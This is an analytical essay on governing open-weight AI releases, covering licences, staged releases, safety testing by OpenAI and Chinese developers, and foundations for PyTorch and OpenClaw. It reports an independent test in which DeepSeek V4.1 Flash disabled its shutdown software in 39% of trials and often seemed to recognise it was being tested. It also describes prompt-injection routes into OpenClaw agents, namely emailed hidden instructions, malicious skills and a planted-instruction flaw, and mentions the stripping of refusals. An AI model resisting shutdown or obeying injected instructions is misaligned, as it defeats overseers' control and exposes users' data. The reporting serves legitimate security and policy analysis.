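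The House chairs estimated that someone could strip the safeguards from one of Z.AI's most capable models for a few thousand dollars of computing, which weakens the claim that safeguards are the main protection against misuse. Companies that host models can prevent misuse more effectively, as Google's rules for Gemma 4 on its own servers suggest, but they can't control private copies, so preventing misuse of those depends mostly on the law.

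How much protection was lost therefore depends on whether the law already prohibited the use. Illegal surveillance remains illegal regardless of Nvidia's licence. DeepSeek's ban on military use went much further than most countries' laws, and its ban on automated decisions may have too. Removing a model's guardrails is generally legal in itself, so users were free to do it once Nvidia dropped its clause.

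That clause could also have been unusually easy to enforce, because people who upload abliterated models often say so in the model's name. Nvidia could have told Hugging Face that the uploader no longer had a right to distribute the model, without proving that anyone had used it for harm. The October version would have been harder to enforce, because Nvidia would also have had to check for a similar guardrail. Under OpenMDW, Nvidia can only ask Hugging Face to apply the site's own rules. Nvidia is not known to have requested such a takedown while it had the clause.

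A written ban can also set a norm, which matters most for the businesses that Amodei did not expect to be dangerous. An insurer's compliance department might read DeepSeek's ban on fully automated decisions and insist that a person review each cancelled policy, even though a criminal would ignore the ban. The benefit is hard to measure, because an insurer that changes its plans has no reason to announce it. The benefit also depends on the same caution that made customers' lawyers dislike these licences. Google and Nvidia could have kept some of it by publishing their old lists of banned uses as advice, without threatening to end anyone's licence, although a compliance department would probably give advice less weight than a contract.

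## Releases that were delayed, withdrawn or made with little testing

If a licence doesn't restrict how a model is used, the developer's last chance to prevent misuse is to hold the model back. Doing so can stop people who would ignore a licence, but it also makes honest users wait, and a rival may release a better model in the meantime.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only the smallest of the model's four versions, about a twelfth of that size. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, it watched for misuse and gave outside researchers time to study the model.

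In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell University survey of how credible people found the model's writing, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

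It is hard to tell from this whether the delay prevented anything. Perhaps the smaller versions were too weak to be worth misusing, or OpenAI had overestimated the danger. The delay also stopped being effective before it ended, because in August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

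OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2, so it lost little by delaying the model's release, though critics accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. It had more at stake with GPT-3 in 2020, when it sold access to the model through an online service and kept the weights private, giving both commercial and safety reasons.

Volunteers founded EleutherAI that July to build an open equivalent. In March 2021 they published GPT-Neo, whose largest version had 2.7 billion parameters, more than GPT-2. They released a model with 6 billion parameters in June and one with 20 billion in February 2022, still far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion.

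Connor Leahy, one of the founders, had changed his mind about publishing. As a student in 2019, he announced that he had reproduced GPT-2, then withheld his copy after talking to OpenAI and others because he didn't want to undermine a norm of caution. In 2021 he argued for release, writing that safety researchers outside the large companies needed a model they could examine and that well-funded groups could already build their own.

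Leahy's second argument works best for models that are well behind the leaders, as EleutherAI's were. It also shows how little control OpenAI had, since the company could decide when to publish its own weights but couldn't stop anyone with enough computing power from repeating the work.

### LAION-5B and the links to abuse images

LAION, a German nonprofit run mostly by volunteers, published the dataset LAION-5B in March 2022. It lists more than five billion links to web images, with captions. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators.

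In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of leading to child abuse material. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel searched partly by comparing the images' digital fingerprints, called hashes, with those of known abuse images, so nobody had to look at the pictures.

LAION took the dataset offline as Thiel's report came out. On 30 August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 entries that matched lists of links and hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Stanford, including the 1,008 from Thiel's report. With this method, volunteers don't have to handle illegal images, but it finds only material that a child protection group has already recorded.

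Ordinary spot checks would not have found the problem earlier. If 2,236 entries in five billion are bad, someone who inspects 10,000 at random has less than a 1% chance of seeing one. LAION had tried to filter illegal material automatically, but the hash lists it used in 2024 were a much better tool, and LAION could have sought them before the first release.

LAION could not recall the copies that companies and universities already had. It urged them to switch to the new version and gave them a way to find the entries it had removed and delete them from their old copies. Thiel had also reported the web addresses to child protection groups, which could ask the sites to delete the images. Once a site does so, the link stops working in every copy of the dataset.

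A model that has already learned from the pictures can't be cleaned the way a dataset can. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page until the month LAION published its cleaned dataset.

Researchers lost access to the official dataset for eight months after LAION withdrew it. But LAION had no customers to lose, and leaving the links online could have exposed it to prosecution. Almost any organisation would have done the same, so the withdrawal is weak evidence on the fourth test, whether a project keeps a commitment to its own disadvantage.

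### WizardLM-2's missed test

On 15 April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models adapted from other developers' open models. They withdrew the models a day later. Microsoft's release process required toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive text. The team apologised, saying it had accidentally missed this test because it had not released a model for months and did not know the new process. It promised to finish the test quickly and publish the models again.

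Users had already downloaded the weights under Apache 2.0, which allows redistribution, and soon put copies on Hugging Face. Microsoft did not republish the models in the months that followed, so the public still had the untested models but never got the test results. Microsoft could have helped the people using those copies more by completing the test and publishing the results, even without reposting the models.

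Microsoft had the authority to stop the release and a rule that should have prevented it, but the team could upload the weights without anyone checking that it had followed the rule. Giving the upload password to someone outside the team would have been an easy remedy. The missed test would probably have taken the team a few days.

### gpt-oss and the worst-case test

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the new open-weight models in June for research reasons. On 11 July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again so that the company could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI released the models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

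OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its gpt-oss models and trained them to refuse harmful requests. But the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could train the refusals away. Testing the models only as released would therefore have missed the main risk.

In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

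Few open developers had attempted anything like this. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the commentator thezvi wrote of such risks that "the historical way to deal with these challenges is to ignore them".

Because the tests took so much computing, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods rather than repeat the tests. One of them, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2025), made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while the totals in METR's summary add up to eight. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the urgent recommendations and only partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for a "High" rating. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot check how close gpt-oss came to them.

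METR had little influence over the release. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

The review also left out an important downstream risk. OpenAI's study assumed an attacker with limited resources. If a biology company retrained gpt-oss at great expense for legitimate research and then published the resulting model, a much less capable attacker could build on it. METR noted that this case was outside the study's scope.

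OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests, and the company's leadership had the final say. By postponing the release in July, OpenAI lost about two and a half weeks in a competitive market. Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2 the same day Altman announced the postponement. OpenAI therefore kept its promise to test despite competitive pressure. The test result was good, so it is unknown whether OpenAI would have cancelled the release after a bad one.

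### What Chinese developers tested

By early 2025 Chinese companies were "clearly producing models at AI's frontier", particularly open ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Some had also made voluntary safety promises. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, was one of the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to set risk thresholds and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge on matters such as testing and transparency.

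The promises had little visible effect on the next releases. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 reported how well the model reasoned but included no tests for dangerous abilities. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation to the version published in *Nature* that September, after peer reviewers asked for more detail. By then R1 had been available to download for eight months.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the developer had reported no benchmark results for hacking ability, resistance to attempts to hijack an AI agent, or safeguards. CAISI ran its own tests in all three areas.

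CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, about equal to a closed Anthropic model released in February. It refused most openly malicious requests, but none of the ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software without stated bad intent. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but far more than American ones. It resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

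CAISI points out that these tests understate the risk in one respect, because it left the model's refusals in place even though they can be removed. Z.AI later released GLM-5.3 in stages, with the weights last, which at least gave outsiders a chance to find a problem while the company could still act on it.

Moonshot also left a short gap before publishing weights. It launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Four days before that deadline, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from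 trying.

The simulation had no defenders or alarms, so one success in ten doesn't mean K3 could break into a well-run company. The assessment was also preliminary, and UK AISI had planned to run its usual tests only after the weights were public. Neither government could have stopped the release, and Moonshot went ahead with it.

Moonshot had good commercial reasons not to wait. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* noted that publishing K3's weights could spread the model far beyond the company's own computers and help Moonshot compete with American developers that keep their weights private.

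Three months later, Moonshot gave up some of a model's ability for safety. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so attackers who download it get a more capable tool than they had before.

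Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest promise because the absolute frontier includes closed models, which only their developers can run. Moonshot could keep it and still publish the open-weight model most capable of hacking, as long as some closed model was better.

Independent testers can also find problems that a developer has not reported, but usually after people have started to rely on the model. The Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026, without funding or special access from the company. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several areas, including blackmail scenarios. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown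 software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. In the week after its release, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. Fangcun's findings came too late to affect the launch, but could help those developers write better instructions for the model.

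In general, open-weight AI models "are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight", as CBS News put it in an October 2026 headline, but the amount of testing differs greatly between companies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, found significant disparities in safety practices and no standard that developers commonly follow.

### DeepSeek's rules for future releases

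On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its models, almost two years after it dropped the use restrictions from its licence for R1. It plans to approve online services and downloadable weights separately. Before publishing weights, it will test the model without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters do not come with the download.

The rules cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the best open-weight and closed models and places it in one of three tiers. The table is based on TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

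| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Follow the standard safety procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Compare the risk with set red lines, reduce it, consider a phased release and get its ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Document a sufficient safety margin below the red lines and get the committee's approval |

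A model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking would still be rated L3 for cyberattacks, which is sensible. But testing a DeepSeek model without its online filters is milder than OpenAI's test, for which OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be dangerous. The DeepSeek model may still have the refusals it learned in training, which an attacker would also remove.

The tiers are also relative to other companies' models, so a model can move down a tier without changing. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that matches the best closed models at hacking, and withholds the weights. If another company later publishes the weights of a stronger hacking model, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 for hacking, and DeepSeek can release it under the standard procedure.

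OpenAI relied partly on a comparison of this kind when it asked whether gpt-oss would advance what open models could do in biology. The reasoning is sound for a single release, since weights that add nothing to what people can already download do little further harm. But it allows capabilities to rise steadily over many releases. If every new open model is 3% more capable than the last, and every developer calls that marginal, models will be 34% more capable after ten releases. DeepSeek's red lines should stop such an increase at some point, but the company will use expert opinion rather than fixed numbers to judge whether a model has crossed them.

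DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the members come from management and from teams such as security, legal, product and operations, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. Although the policy separates the staff who evaluate a model from those who release it, the committee consists mainly of employees, some from teams that want the product to ship. In each model's documentation, DeepSeek must state the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing the model, but it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin.

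Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubted whether companies will strictly follow rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. But DeepSeek's commercial interests may not always conflict with its rules. If it rates a model L3 and withholds the weights, it can still sell access online, and no other company can undercut it with the same model. Withholding the weights could therefore be profitable, which would make the decision hard to credit to safety, as it was with Meta's Muse Spark. Withholding a model from paying customers as well would be better evidence that DeepSeek was putting safety first.

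Alibaba made a similar choice without any such policy. It offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as a service. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) says this was most likely for business reasons, since Alibaba wants customers for its large cloud business. Alibaba resumed publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8.

### Whether Beijing would stop a release

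Webster thinks the Chinese government certainly has the power to stop a company from publishing weights, and must therefore have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. The US government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones, which MacCarthy (2026) objected to in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged open source in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after K3's launch. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that he also called for laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open-weight distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Webster instead sees a government that wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Meinhardt,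 Nong and colleagues had warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that state support for open models might not last.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a ban, because the state already watches Chinese networks closely and the largest models can require hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks a serious cyberattack, or proof that a model can help create a new pathogen, is more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, officials might order developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning publication.

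In mid-October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities. If officials decided that publishing weights counts as an export, the rules could cover a model like K3. Moonshot announced its filtered K3.1 Pro the following week. The company had presumably begun removing the data before the proposal appeared, but it may have expected such rules, so its restraint may not have been voluntary.

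Chinese officials may also think they have time to wait. People in Silicon Valley generally estimate that the leading Chinese open models are about six months behind the best American ones, and Chinese experts told Webster that any extraordinary danger would therefore probably appear in the United States first. That reasoning is weaker where the gap has closed. Within a day of its launch, K3 ranked above Anthropic's most advanced model at the time on a well-known leaderboard for website coding. An American warning would also help Beijing only with models not yet published, so it would come too late for K3.

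## What nonprofit foundations protected at PyTorch and OpenClaw

DeepSeek wrote its own release rules, and its employees will apply them. Some open projects instead give part of that control to a nonprofit foundation, so that no single company can change the terms when it wants more revenue. PyTorch, the software that most AI developers use to build and train models, moved from Meta to a foundation in 2022. OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a person's computer, got a foundation in 2026, after its founder joined OpenAI.

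### What a foundation controls

A foundation usually owns a project's name and logo, receives money from companies, and decides which licences the project may use. Its directors approve the budget and hire staff. The maintainers normally keep control of the code, choosing features, reviewing changes and publishing new versions.

The name matters most in a dispute. If a foundation had owned the Redis trademark, the company would have had to launch its stricter version under a new name, and Valkey's developers might have kept the old one.

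Companies commonly pay to join a foundation, and larger fees often buy a seat on the board. The OpenInfra Foundation, which looks after open software for data centres, has Platinum and Gold corporate members as well as individual members. An individual member may work for a Platinum or Gold member, so a company can take part through its employees as well as by paying fees.

A foundation has little leverage when one company employs all the maintainers, as Buoyant did at Linkerd.

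Foundations also protect only what their purpose covers. The Rust Foundation's main purpose, under its *Bylaws*, is to support and promote the project that develops the Rust programming language. Under American tax law, the Linux Foundation is a trade association, which serves its members' common interests, while OpenClaw's foundation is a charity and must serve the public. Neither status requires a foundation to stop people from misusing its software.

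Founders could write such a duty into the rules. Suppose Larkspur, the invented speech-recognition company, gives its trademark to a foundation that allows the name only on models with the surveillance ban. If a security firm wants a version without the ban, Larkspur can sell it one, but only under a new name that customers don't recognize.

### PyTorch after Meta gave up control

Meta, then called Facebook, released PyTorch in 2017 under a permissive, BSD-style licence. By 2022 many of Meta's competitors and suppliers depended on PyTorch, which Meta controlled. In September 2022 Meta transferred it to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Meta, previously the sole owner, shared the first governing board with AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia.

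The board handles business matters such as the budget, the trademark and events. A hierarchy of maintainers makes the technical decisions. Module maintainers look after parts of the program, core maintainers oversee the whole, and a lead core maintainer settles disputes. They hold these posts as individuals and can keep them after changing jobs. Nvidia therefore can't buy a maintainer's post with its membership fee. It can, however, hire someone who already has one, or pay its engineers to work on PyTorch until the other maintainers promote them.

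Meta kept a strong technical position after the transfer. Soumith Chintala, a Meta engineer who had helped create PyTorch, stayed on as lead core maintainer. He left both Meta and PyTorch in November 2025. The project has continued without him, which is some evidence that it no longer depends on one person.

The researchers Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle found that Meta contributed less to PyTorch after the transfer, while outside companies contributed more. The increase came mainly from chip makers. Companies that used PyTorch to build their own products did not noticeably increase their contributions. This makes sense, because a chip that runs PyTorch badly is hard to sell, and improving the software is less risky for a chip maker when no single company can take it back.

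None of this was meant to prevent harmful uses. When Meta announced the foundation, it set out four principles: openness, neutral branding, fairness, and a strong technical identity. PyTorch's licence allows any use, and Stable Diffusion and many of the add-ons used to make deepfakes were built with it. The foundation's members compete with one another and sell to very different customers, so they would probably struggle to agree on a list of forbidden uses even if they wanted one.

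The companies that fund PyTorch's foundation do have a common interest in secure software. In late December 2022, people who installed an experimental Linux version of PyTorch also got a malicious program, because an attacker had uploaded it to a public site under the name of a component that PyTorch needed. The maintainers renamed the component and warned users. An attack like this can hurt the funders, whereas a deepfake usually hurts someone who has nothing to do with PyTorch.

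### The Agentic AI Foundation

In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation for software that AI agents use. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to other programs and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose. The three companies became leading members alongside Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft.

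PyTorch had one owner that gave up control, while this foundation began with projects from several companies, including two direct rivals. But much as at PyTorch, member companies provide the money and each project's maintainers keep making the technical decisions.

Most of the software that could fail is outside the foundation. Independent developers write thousands of MCP servers, the programs that give a model access to a particular tool. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) tracked 53 reported flaws in these servers. Developers took an average of 37.3 days to repair the flaws they fixed, and the unfixed ones had been public for an average of 92.3 days. Developers gave 33 of the flaws high priority and never responded to three. The foundation looks after the MCP standard but doesn't employ these developers, so it can't order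 them to repair flaws.

### How OpenClaw grew and its founder joined OpenAI

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on 29 January. A user connects it to an AI model and to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, then sends it requests. It can clear an inbox, check the user in for a flight, edit files and run commands.

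More than 200,000 people starred OpenClaw on GitHub within weeks of its relaunch, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). The project did not yet have a mature process for handling security reports.

OpenClaw quickly drew warnings. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) recounts that one user reported the agent "went rogue" and sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage. Security experts were more worried about what they called a "lethal trifecta": the agent can read private data, takes in content from strangers, and can send information out. A stranger could email the user hidden instructions telling the agent to look up passwords and forward them. If the agent followed those instructions, the stranger would get the passwords without breaking into anything.

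The project had also become expensive to run. Steinberger told Fortune (2026) that he was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta approached him personally, but Steinberger chose OpenAI because he needed access to the "latest toys" to expand the project. *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) quotes his 14 February post announcing the decision, in which he wrote that he wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use" and that this would take more thought about safety.

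OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised the next day that the program would "live in a foundation as an open source project". Steinberger wrote that OpenAI already sponsored OpenClaw and had made "strong commitments" to let him spend time on it, according to MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*.

A week later, Olson (2026) described the program as "now in the hands of OpenAI" in *OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI*. This was wrong about ownership, since OpenAI had hired the founder but not bought the project, though it fairly described who employed the person making most of the decisions.

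### What the OpenClaw Foundation promised and what it left open

The OpenClaw Foundation was in place by July 2026. In *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation*, a post on the OpenClaw blog, it promised to keep the program "MIT licensed, open, and independent" and said it wanted to be the Switzerland of AI, where every laboratory's models could connect. The post also said that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones".

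The foundation named ten full-time staff, six of them engineers. Its largest donor is the University of Michigan. OpenAI, another major donor, also pays for the computing that the project uses to run AI models. The post adds, without giving terms, that OpenAI has committed to keeping OpenClaw open and independent. The software company Red Hat, which already employed a core maintainer, became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

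OpenClaw's foundation reportedly has a charter and a technical steering committee. It does not appear to have published its bylaws, a full list of directors or any rules on conflicts of interest. Its announcement also leaves out who owns the OpenClaw trademark. Other foundations are more open. The Rust Foundation publishes its bylaws, and the Commonhaus Foundation, which supports smaller open-source projects, has a policy for disclosing and managing personal or financial interests.

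Without those documents, outsiders can't tell whether the directors could remove Steinberger from his technical role, or whether a director who works for a donor has to abstain when that donor's interests come up. Some of the missing information should become public in time, because an American charity of this size normally has to file a public tax return every year, listing its directors and stating whether it has a conflict-of-interest policy. The public version does not have to name the donors.

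The missing rules also affect the promise to keep the MIT licence. As at Redis, the permissive licence would let the foundation put stricter terms on later versions without asking its thousands of contributors. The directors would therefore decide whether those versions stay under MIT, and the public doesn't know how many directors would have to agree to a change.

### OpenClaw's security before and after companies sent engineers

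When Steinberger joined OpenAI, few people were checking OpenClaw for flaws. AISLE, a security company, counted 73 published advisories (notices describing a security flaw), including 15 for flaws that its own automated system had found. About 3,400 proposed changes were waiting for a maintainer's review. AISLE has its own product to promote, but the advisories published soon afterward showed that many flaws had still been undiscovered.

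Suwansathit and colleagues studied 470 advisories filed by 15 April and found that many came from a few design mistakes. OpenClaw decided whose messages to obey partly from details that people can change on some messaging platforms. If a user had told the agent to trust a colleague's account name, an attacker might only have needed to adopt that name. OpenClaw also blocked dangerous commands by examining their text, and attackers could get past this check by writing the same command differently.

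Moderate flaws could also add up to a severe one. The researchers combined the flaws from three advisories, none rated above high, into an attack that could take control of a user's computer without logging in. Fixing one part of the program at a time does little against such attacks, because each part has its own rules for whom to trust.

Several companies then sent help, which Steinberger describes in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, another post on the OpenClaw blog. Nvidia contributed engineering time early on, Tencent added full-time maintainers for security, and OpenAI provided a tool that searches the code for flaws. Steinberger used to publish every release alone. Now a foundation employee works on releases with him, and automatic tests run on each proposed change. The team also moved features out of the core program into plugins, so there is less code for an attacker to exploit.

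By 30 April the project had received 1,309 reports. The maintainers had published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports of critical flaws. Some of the rejected reports described only the agent's ability to run commands, which is its intended function.

Steinberger says the number of incoming reports has fallen significantly, but the evidence from published advisories is more mixed. The last row of this table is the difference between Suwansathit and colleagues' total and the project's own, so it is valid only if both counted the same records.

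| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
| 16 to 30 April | 65 | 4.3 |

The rate of advisories fell by about two thirds from its peak in late February, but only back to its starting level. The program may still have been safer in April than in January, because more people were looking for flaws by then, and a team with more engineers can confirm and publish them faster. A rising count can even reflect better security work, so advisories are a poor measure of progress.

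An outside audit is better evidence. The security firm Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme in which security engineers check suspected flaws before passing them to maintainers and help write the fixes. The results were public by September. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's own report, the auditors confirmed 24 flaws, of which two were high severity, sixteen medium and six low. None was critical, whereas the maintainers had published fourteen critical advisories by the end of April. The project reported that it had fixed everything that needed action.

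One audit can't show that no critical flaws remain, and OpenAI, which ran the programme, has a stake in OpenClaw's reputation. Some of the auditors' findings also resembled the older design mistakes. For example, permissions did not always carry over correctly when a request took several steps, and an agent could keep using access after its owner had withdrawn it.

OpenClaw's figures don't include how long repairs take, so nobody can compare its repair time with the 37 days for MCP servers or tell whether the new engineers made repairs faster.

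### Default settings and malicious add-ons

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach on a computer. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw never enforced this limit itself, so the protection depended on how each user had set up other software. Steinberger advises groups and companies to turn sandboxing on, and says OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent. Under his rules, it is normal for an agent without a sandbox to be able to read every file, so the count of advisories leaves out the risk from weak default settings.

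He reasonably objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says the researchers had switched off the guardrails and given the agents broad access, so the results don't show what an ordinary user would experience. But ordinary users still have to know that a sandbox exists and is worth using. The foundation is proud that many of them had never written a line of code before, and such users are unlikely to change a security setting.

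Many users have set up OpenClaw dangerously. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 copies that anyone could reach over the internet. More than 15,000 of them had known flaws that could let an attacker run commands. Their owners may have missed an update or exposed the program by mistake, and fixes in the next version don't help them until they install it.

Add-ons called "skills" are a separate danger. These are sets of instructions and code for particular tasks, which OpenClaw users can download from a site called ClawHub. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 300 malicious skills on ClawHub and similar sites, and hundreds more that leaked passwords or other credentials. One malicious skill in Suwansathit and colleagues' study worked only by giving instructions to the AI model, so it bypassed the filter for dangerous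 commands.

The project rebuilt ClawHub's security with help from Convex, which supplies some of its infrastructure. In one month the team closed more than 700 moderation cases, but about 460 were appeals from authors whose harmless skills the automatic scanner had flagged. Criminals also kept getting malicious skills through. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported several new ones in June, including two that stole information from Mac computers.

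Company help also brought some new weaknesses. Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with Nvidia's open models and a more secure environment for running the agent. In August, Waqas (2026) reported in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* that a network setting in the package allowed a malicious website to plant lasting instructions in a user's agent. In November, Perry (2026) argued in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* that the program was very useful but still a major security challenge for businesses.

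Relying on companies probably made OpenClaw's code safer on balance. A volunteer team, most of whom had day jobs, could hardly have handled 1,309 reports in under four months while also rebuilding ClawHub and preparing for an audit. The companies had good reason to help, because Microsoft and others were building products on OpenClaw that would inherit its flaws. There is less evidence that ordinary people now set it up more safely.

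### OpenAI's own foundation

OpenAI, which employs Steinberger and gives money to his foundation, is itself controlled by a nonprofit. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that he returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but employees and investors could pressure the board into reversing its decision.

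OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after a year of review by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. The business became a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public purpose against profit. According to the foundation, its board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the company. Neither PyTorch's principles nor the OpenClaw Foundation's promises include comparable safety oversight.

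The arrangement is weaker in practice than on paper, because nearly the same people run both bodies. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review published a year after the agreement, reports that only two of the foundation's eleven directors don't also sit on the company's board. One is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before California's deadline for adding such a director. The review concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent.

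This criticism comes from opponents of the restructuring, but the overlap is a matter of record and creates a real problem. If the safety committee wanted to delay a profitable model, it would have to persuade a board on which nine of eleven members are also responsible for the company's results. California at least has a signed agreement it can cite if OpenAI neglects its terms, while nobody outside the OpenClaw Foundation is known to have a similar agreement with the foundation.

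### Influence without ownership

Supporters say neutral foundations prevent capture, where one company takes control of a project others rely on. PyTorch's history supports this view. Meta gave up the name and the sole right to make financial decisions, competitors contributed more work, and the project continued after its leader left. OpenTofu and Valkey, which started under the Linux Foundation, also drew contributors from many companies.

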